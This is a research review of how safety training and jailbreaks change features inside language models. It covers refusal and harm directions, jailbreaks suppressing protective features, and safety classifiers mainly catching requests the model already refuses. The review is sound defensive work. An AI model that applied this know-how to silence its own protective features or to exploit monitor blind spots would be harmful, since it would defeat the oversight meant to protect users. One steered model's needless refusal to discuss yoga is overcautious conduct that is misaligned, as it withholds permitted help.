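Even a small change in the activations can greatly alter which features are active. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned four copies of the chat model Gemma 3 1B, each on a different task, and compared them with the original. At every layer measured, the copies' activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 with the original's. SAE feature strengths changed much more, especially at layer 22 of 26.

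| Training task | Similarity of SAE features, layer 7 | Similarity of SAE features, layer 22 | Switched features listed, layer 7 | Switched features listed, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.898 | 0.707 | 30 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 0.894 | 0.708 | 10 | 20 |
| Logical inference | 0.874 | 0.557 | 10 | 10 |
| Calling software tools | 0.949 | 0.873 | 10 | 50 |

The contrast could arise because all activations share a large common component. For example, if training changes an activation from (100, 3, 0) to (100, 0, 3), the cosine similarity is 0.999 because the first number dominates. But if the SAE treats the 100 as a constant offset, one feature has switched off and another has switched on. SAE features also have thresholds, so a slight shift can turn a weak feature off. Chopra did not compare the changes from training with random shifts of the same size, so it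 is unclear how much of the change is specific to training.

Chopra concludes from the last two columns that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mainly affects early layers. Chopra found the main directions in which the activations had shifted and moved the original activations along each one. For each direction that switched an unusual number of features on or off, Chopra listed the ten features that switched most often. The counts of 30 and 10 therefore reflect three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, not the total number of features that safety training affected. By the similarity measure, safety training changed the features most at layer 22, as the other tasks did. The evidence that safety training differs from the other tasks in which layers it affects is therefore weak. The original model had already been through chat training, so the experiment measured the effect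 of additional safety training.

Only 2 of the 40 features listed for safety training had descriptions related to safety. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models fine-tuned to behave well or badly. Only 7% to 27% of SAE features changed in strength, and most of the features with the largest changes had no evident connection to alignment. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) also found that the changes from mathematics training were concentrated in a small share of features. Narrow fine-tuning evidently leaves many features unchanged, perhaps including some that would be useful for detecting harm.

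Pan and colleagues measured the effect of refusal training without an SAE. They fitted the linear map that best predicts an activation after training from the activation before it,

$$h_{\text{after}} \approx W h_{\text{before}} + b,$$

and decomposed *W* − *I* into separate directions, where *I* is the identity matrix. If training changed nothing, *W* would equal *I* and there would be no directions to find. With supervised training, a single direction accounted for the change in the first ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and the number of directions peaked around layer 20. This doesn't match Chopra's pattern, in which safety training had more unusual directions early on.

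Besides the dominant direction for refusal, smaller ones represented role play and fictional settings. In the early layers, some directions predicted refusal about as well as an ordinary probe, although they were nearly perpendicular to it. Pan and colleagues suggest that the probe combines several safety features into one direction. They also warn that their method can miss features the model had before training, such as those for recognizing toxic content, because training may not have changed them.

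### The selection problem

The usual way of choosing safety features can also miss features for harms that safety training didn't cover. Suppose a base model has one feature for threats and one for fraud, each with a strength of 5 on harmful prompts of its kind and 0 elsewhere. Safety training covers only threats, so the trained model refuses threats and answers requests for help with fraud. If a researcher subtracts each feature's mean strength on the answered prompts from its mean strength on the refused ones, the threat feature gets 5 − 0 = 5 and the fraud feature gets 0 − 5 = −5. She keeps the threat feature, though training already covers threats, and discards the fraud feature, which would identify the harmful prompts the model answers. Comparing refused prompts with harmless ones doesn't help, because the fraud feature has a strength of 0 on both and so gets 0.

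Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, set out to find safety features that are easy to overlook because other features hold them down. But they began by ranking features by

$$\bar a_{\text{refused}}\, N_{\text{refused}} - \bar a_{\text{harmless}}\, N_{\text{harmless}},$$

where *N* is the number of prompts in a group that activate the feature and $\bar a$ is its mean strength on those prompts. They kept only features with a positive result. This can find a feature that is active when the model refuses and inactive during a jailbreak. It can't find one that is inactive on every prompt the model refuses.

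The problem affects classifiers too, because they tend to miss the requests that the model fails to refuse. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested seven classifiers on several versions of 647 harmful requests. Four were text guards, and three read the model's activations. At a 1% false alarm rate, all seven caught a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered. On the version that the model answered most often, the ratio of the two shares ranged from 1.1 to 6.4. Combining classifiers helped little at the same false alarm rate.

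Karne also measured the model's activations along a direction for harmfulness. Requests the model refused averaged 3.1 to 4.9 standard deviations above harmless text, while those it answered averaged 1.2 to 1.5. The trained model still represented some harm in the requests it answered. Karne did not examine the base model, so the weaker signal may come from safety training or may have existed before that training.

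Choosing features by human labels instead of refusals would solve part of the problem. In the example, the fraud feature would stand out again if the trained model still computed it strongly. If training had weakened the feature, it might be visible only in the base model. The same applies to a separate guard model and the base model its developers started from.

Base models may not be an easy alternative, however. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) reports that two Llama base models scored 0.48 and 0.69 on a measure of how clearly a model separates harmful from harmless prompts, while most chat models scored above 4. The test used only 16 pairs of prompts, but it suggests that a researcher might do better to look for features of specific harms in base models, such as fraud, than for a general harm feature.

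### A direct test

Whether the base model's features reveal misses is a question that an experiment could answer in three steps:

1. Run labelled harmful and harmless prompts through the base model. Choose the SAE features with the largest difference $g_j^{\text{base}}$ between their mean strengths on the two groups, and fix the list before examining the trained model.
2. Run the same prompts, in the same format, through the safety-trained model and compute $s_j = g_j^{\text{trained}} / g_j^{\text{base}}$. A value near 1 means that training left the feature's response to harm about as strong as before. A value near 0 means that the response has nearly disappeared, and a fresh probe could then check whether the information is still there in another direction.
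3. Take new harmful prompts and compare the classifier's miss rate on those that activate the chosen features with its miss rate on those that activate random features. The random features should be active about as often and as strongly in the base model, and the two groups of prompts should be similar in length and severity.

If the classifier missed 60 of 200 prompts with the chosen features and 24 of 200 with random ones, the chosen features would help predict misses. If it missed 24 in both groups, they would be no better than random features. The comparison with random features matters because, in Li and colleagues' work on toxic prompts, texts written for random features produced about half of the total gain.

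The values of $s_j$ would help explain the result. If dampening causes misses, the miss rate should be highest for features with a low $s_j$. If training instead never connected some features to refusal, the model would also miss many prompts whose features have an $s_j$ near 1.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have carried out all three steps. Galichin and colleagues came closest. They selected features in the base model and used the same dictionary on the chat model, but they measured the effect on refusal rather than which inputs a classifier misses, and they had no matched random features. Karne measured misses in detail, but only with trained models. Much of the necessary material exists, because Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs for six base models that all have public chat versions.

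## Protective features that jailbreaks silence

Safety training changes how a model responds to all later inputs. A jailbreak does not change the model's weights, but it can weaken features that would otherwise have led to a refusal while the model processes that one prompt. To identify these features, researchers first had to work out how a model represents refusal.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Ablating the resulting direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga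 could be dangerous.

Other directions can control refusal too. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports sets of up to five perpendicular directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. Any mixture of the directions in a set, with non-negative weights, also strengthens refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are too vague or beyond the model's abilities. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6, but strengthening any of the 11 raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusal.

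The 2024 experiment also did not show whether its direction, the difference between the averages, represents harm, refusal or both, because the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones.

### Harm and refusal as separate signals

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by including prompts on which the model made a mistake, either answering a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations for harmful requests that the model answered resembled those for harmful requests that it refused. At the end of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, activations for the answered harmful requests resembled those for answered harmless ones. The activations at the earlier position apparently encoded the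 harm, while those at the later position reflected the decision to answer.

The difference between harmful and harmless requests at the earlier position gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1, according to slides by Zhao and colleagues. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers distinguished them by asking the model whether a request could cause harm and allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. The model normally answered "No" for a harmless request. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

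This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than trigger refusals, because a model doesn't refuse by saying "Certainly". It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged. In an example from the slides, adding the refusal direction also made the model answer "No" about a harmful request, so the direction may only make words like "No" more likely. Zhao and colleagues agreed, in reply to a reader's question, that it may mediate refusal in this shallow way.

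Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied how harm and refusal signals are connected in chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They looked for SAE features that affect refusal in seven categories of harm, and treated the features common to all seven as refusal features and the rest as harm features. Setting the harm features to negative values weakened the refusal features by 48% on Gemma and 51% on Llama. Doing the same to a much larger set of random features weakened them by 5% and 19%. Harm features therefore help activate refusal features. The division between the two is rough, however, because a feature found in only one category could still represent a particular kind of refusal.

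They then compared jailbreak prompts with rewritten versions that stated the harmful request openly. The table shows how much weaker the features were in the jailbreak prompts.

| Model | Refusal features, successful jailbreaks | Harm features, successful jailbreaks | Refusal features, failed jailbreaks | Harm features, failed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 73% | 49% | 18% | 30% |
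| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 10% | 10% | 5% |

Some of the drop in refusal features is almost guaranteed because the researchers kept only pairs in which the model refused the open version and answered the successful jailbreak. The harm features are more informative. They barely weakened on Llama but lost about half their strength on Gemma.

A model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. For example, suppose the refusal signal equals the harm signal minus the effect of the surrounding context, and the model refuses when the refusal signal exceeds 1. A plain harmful request with a harm signal of 3 and no context effect has a refusal signal of 3, so the model refuses. If a jailbreak leaves the harm signal at 3 but adds a context effect of 2.5, the refusal signal falls to 0.5 and the model complies. A probe that reads the harm signal would still catch this request, but it would miss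 a jailbreak that lowered the harm signal itself to 0.5.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found both kinds of failure in a study of three types of successful jailbreak on Llama-3.1-8B. Before the model began its answer, one type had weakened only the refusal signal, another only the harm signal, and the third both. For two of the types, the harm signal was strong once the model was writing its answer, but by then the model was already complying. Even for the third type, the signal was somewhat stronger than in harmless answers.

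This suggests reading the harm signal directly instead of relying on the model to refuse. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector from the activations at the end of the instruction. On one type of jailbreak against Qwen2, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for the guard model Llama Guard 3. This was one of the detector's best results, and the two were closer in other tests. The harm signal also changed little when the researchers fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests.

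Chua and colleagues instead trained the model so that harmful prompts would activate both directions. If $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{refuse}}$ are the cosine similarities of the activations with the two directions, the main term in the loss for a harmful prompt is

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{refuse}}),$$

where *m* is the similarity that training aims for. With *m* = 0.4, a prompt that scores 0.5 for harm and 0.1 for refusal has a loss of 0 + 0.3, so training strengthens only the refusal signal. A similar term applies while the model writes its answer. The training reduced the average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak by a factor of about 4.7 on both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, without more refusals of harmless prompts. The training also included ordinary examples of refusals, so the gain may not come entirely from the two directions.

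### Features that other features hold down

Directions like these summarise many features. In October 2026 Swain and Dutta tried to identify the individual features that a jailbreak weakens. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input instead of rebuilding a single activation. About 99% of a transcoder's features are inactive on any given prompt.

A feature can be inactive for two reasons. The input may not drive it at all, or the input may drive it while other active features push it back below its threshold. If an active feature *s* writes in the direction $d_s$, and feature *f* reads the activation through its encoder vector $e_f$, then *s* affects *f* through the weight $w_{s \to f} = d_s \cdot e_f$. A negative weight means that *s* suppresses *f*. Suppose a feature becomes active only if its total input exceeds 2:

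| Feature | Input before suppression | Suppression | Total | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not driven | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Driven but held down | 5 | −4 | 1 | 0 |
| Driven and active | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The top two features have the same strength, so a probe that reads only feature strengths can't distinguish them. But if refusal depends on the feature in the middle row, that feature's inactivity may explain why the model answered a harmful request.

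Swain and Dutta therefore score each feature by three quantities. Drive is how strongly the activation points along the feature's encoder vector, and suppression is the total push from features with negative weights:

$$\alpha_f = e_f \cdot \bar r, \qquad \gamma_f = \sum_{s} |w_{s \to f}|\, \bar a_s.$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average activation over the prompt and $\bar a_s$ is the average strength of suppressor *s*. They average both quantities over the harmful prompts that the model refuses. The remaining quantity, *C*, is the share of refusals that turn into compliance when the researchers ablate the feature. The score is

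$$\text{score}(f) = z_\alpha \cdot z_\gamma \cdot C,$$

where *z* means that they have standardised a quantity, so 0 is the average among the model's features with *C* above zero and 1 is one standard deviation above it. A feature with a drive of 1.5, a suppression of 2 and an effect on refusal of 0.4 scores 1.5 × 2 × 0.4 = 1.2. If its suppression were only 0.1, it would score 0.06.

However, standardised values can be negative, and the product of two negative numbers is positive. A feature with less drive and less suppression than average can therefore score as high as one with more of both. Swain and Dutta note this but don't correct for it. Of the 50 features they list, 17 have two negative values. Setting negative values to zero before multiplying would be a simple fix.

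The score also understates how strongly the input drives the features it is meant to find. Its drive term uses the activation $\bar r$, which already includes what the suppressors have written, so it measures only the drive that remains after suppression. For the feature in the middle row of the table, the measured drive would be 1 rather than 5.

### Suppression under jailbreaks

Swain and Dutta tested five open models with 1 to 8 billion weights on about 86,000 prompts, using another language model to judge the answers. They ablated 50 candidate features in each model, one at a time. Between 78% and 100% of the candidates turned at least one refusal into compliance when ablated, and the most influential one did so for 82.5% of the refusals tested. On Gemma-2-2B, narrow features tended to matter more than broad ones, perhaps because no other feature can replace them. Of the ten features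 the researchers interpreted, one for requests to disclose confidential information had the largest effect, and one that covered nearly every kind of harm had the smallest.

Next they compared refused requests with successful jailbreaks of the same requests, using ten features in each of three instruction-tuned models. Of these 30 features, 20 were less active in the jailbreak, and suppression had increased for 19 of them. The other ten were more active, and suppression had decreased for eight of them. The table shows the highest-scoring feature in each model.

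| Model | Drive | Suppression | Effect on refusal | Score | Suppression in jailbreak | Change in activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.79 | 1.36 | 0.65 | 4.24 | 4.0 times as strong | −80% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.42 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 3.2 times as strong | −60% |
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.72 | −0.68 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 2.3 times as strong | −33% |

The Gemma feature has a positive score only because both its drive and its suppression were below average. Its activation did fall under the jailbreaks, but the score did not identify it for the intended reason. The comparison also leaves out four Gemma features with higher scores, the highest being 9.80, so it can't show whether jailbreaks suppress that model's top-scoring features.

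A rise in suppression doesn't always silence a feature. On Gemma-2-2B, a base model, suppression rose 3.2- to 6.6-fold for all ten features tested, but only three became less active. Some of the others are active only while the model writes its answer, so measurements on the prompt would miss any change. Three others became more active, perhaps because the jailbreak prompts were longer and more elaborate. Longer prompts may also raise the suppression of features unrelated to safety, but the comparison included no random features to test this.

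In a separate experiment, Swain and Dutta did include random features. They left refused prompts unchanged and strengthened the suppressors of one protective feature at a time. With the suppressors at eight times their normal strength, the protective feature's activation fell by 42% on average, and the model complied with 29% of the prompts it had refused. Strengthening random active features from the same layers by the same factor lowered the activation by 6%, and the model complied with 5% of the prompts. The suppressors evidently affect refusal, but such a large increase could also change the model's behaviour in other ways, so the protective feature may not account for the whole effect.

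Restoring a single feature rarely undid a jailbreak. On Gemma-2-2B, setting one feature back to its earlier activation restored refusal for 27 of 182 prompts (14.8%). A feature can be necessary for refusal without being sufficient, which is consistent with Assogba and colleagues' finding that effective protection often took tens to hundreds of features.

The measurements might also help detect harmful prompts. On Gemma-2-2B, a probe that used the three quantities for 50 features separated refused harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.788, compared with 0.657 for one that used the same features' ordinary strengths. The effect on refusal added nothing, because it is the same for every prompt. But the model already refused the harmful prompts in this test, so the result doesn't show whether drive and suppression would reveal harmful prompts that it misses.

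### Shifts towards harmful concepts

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, October 2026) described jailbreaks in almost the opposite terms, as moving the model towards harmful concepts. The researchers chose 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception, and had language models write 1,000 stories for each side of every pair. They computed a vector for each pair from the difference between the two sets' average activations. Using these vectors, they found at least one example of every pair in real conversations or web pages, for each of three model families, that another language model confirmed.

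They then compared 620 harmful prompts with jailbroken versions on three chat models. At the last token before the answer, many of the largest shifts were from a protective concept to its harmful opposite, such as from refusing to help with biological weapons to providing that help. Some other large shifts are harder to interpret, such as one among Llama's ten largest from inclusive to exclusive design, which has no obvious connection with the requests. Scherbakov and colleagues caution that a reading can come from a correlated direction rather than the named concept.

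To test whether the shifts matter, they pushed the activation back towards the protective side and scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. The table gives averages over the 520 AdvBench prompts.

| Model | Jailbreak alone | Pushed towards protective concepts | Pushed in random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.527 | 0.079 | 0.377 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.340 | 0.201 | 0.332 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.103 |

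The protective directions worked much better than random ones on Qwen and Llama, but they made almost no difference on Gemma. Random directions produced a third of the improvement on Qwen, so simply disturbing the activation was enough to defeat some jailbreaks. The researchers chose the five concepts for each model using the same prompts they tested them on, which may have inflated the results. The refusal rate on 100 harmless prompts stayed at or below 0.6%.

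The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because each concept vector is the protective average minus the harmful one. Suppose an activation consists of a protective number and a harmful number, and the vector is (1, −1), so the score is the first number minus the second. A refused prompt with activation (4, 0) scores 4. A jailbreak that weakens the protective feature might change the activation to (1, 0), while one that strengthens a harmful feature might change it to (4, 3). Both score 1, so the concept vectors can't distinguish them, but a transcoder can if it has a separate feature for each number.

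The studies also used different kinds of jailbreak, and a model may respond to each kind differently. Both studies included Qwen3-8B, so researchers could settle the question for that model by measuring its transcoder features on the prompts from the concept-vector study.

Swain and Dutta's results are harder to reconcile with those of Chua and colleagues, whose tests included the same type of jailbreak. Chua and colleagues found that it weakened the harm signal before the answer began but left the refusal signal active, whereas Swain and Dutta describe the weakened features as ones that refusal depends on. The results are compatible if those features detect harm and refusal depends on them indirectly, as in the account of Yeo and colleagues. On Qwen3-8B, the highest-scoring features wrote in directions that pointed away from refusal, so they are probably not simple refusal features. The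 difference may also arise because the two studies used different models.

### Suppression by a prompt and by training

Developers want safety training to suppress features that produce harmful output, such as the toxic neurons in GPT-2, whereas a jailbreak suppresses features that protect against harmful output, perhaps including some that chat training added. A researcher who finds that a feature has become weaker therefore has to know what it does before concluding whether the change makes harmful output more or less likely.

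Unlike training, which can dampen a protective feature across prompts, a jailbreak suppresses it only for the current prompt, and the feature can activate normally on the next plain request. A developer who tests protective features only on plain harmful requests could therefore find that they all work, even though the model is vulnerable to jailbreaks.

A researcher can look for a feature that should have been active on a missed prompt by comparing the prompt with a version of the same request that the model refuses. Examining the missed prompt alone isn't enough, because the feature isn't active on it.
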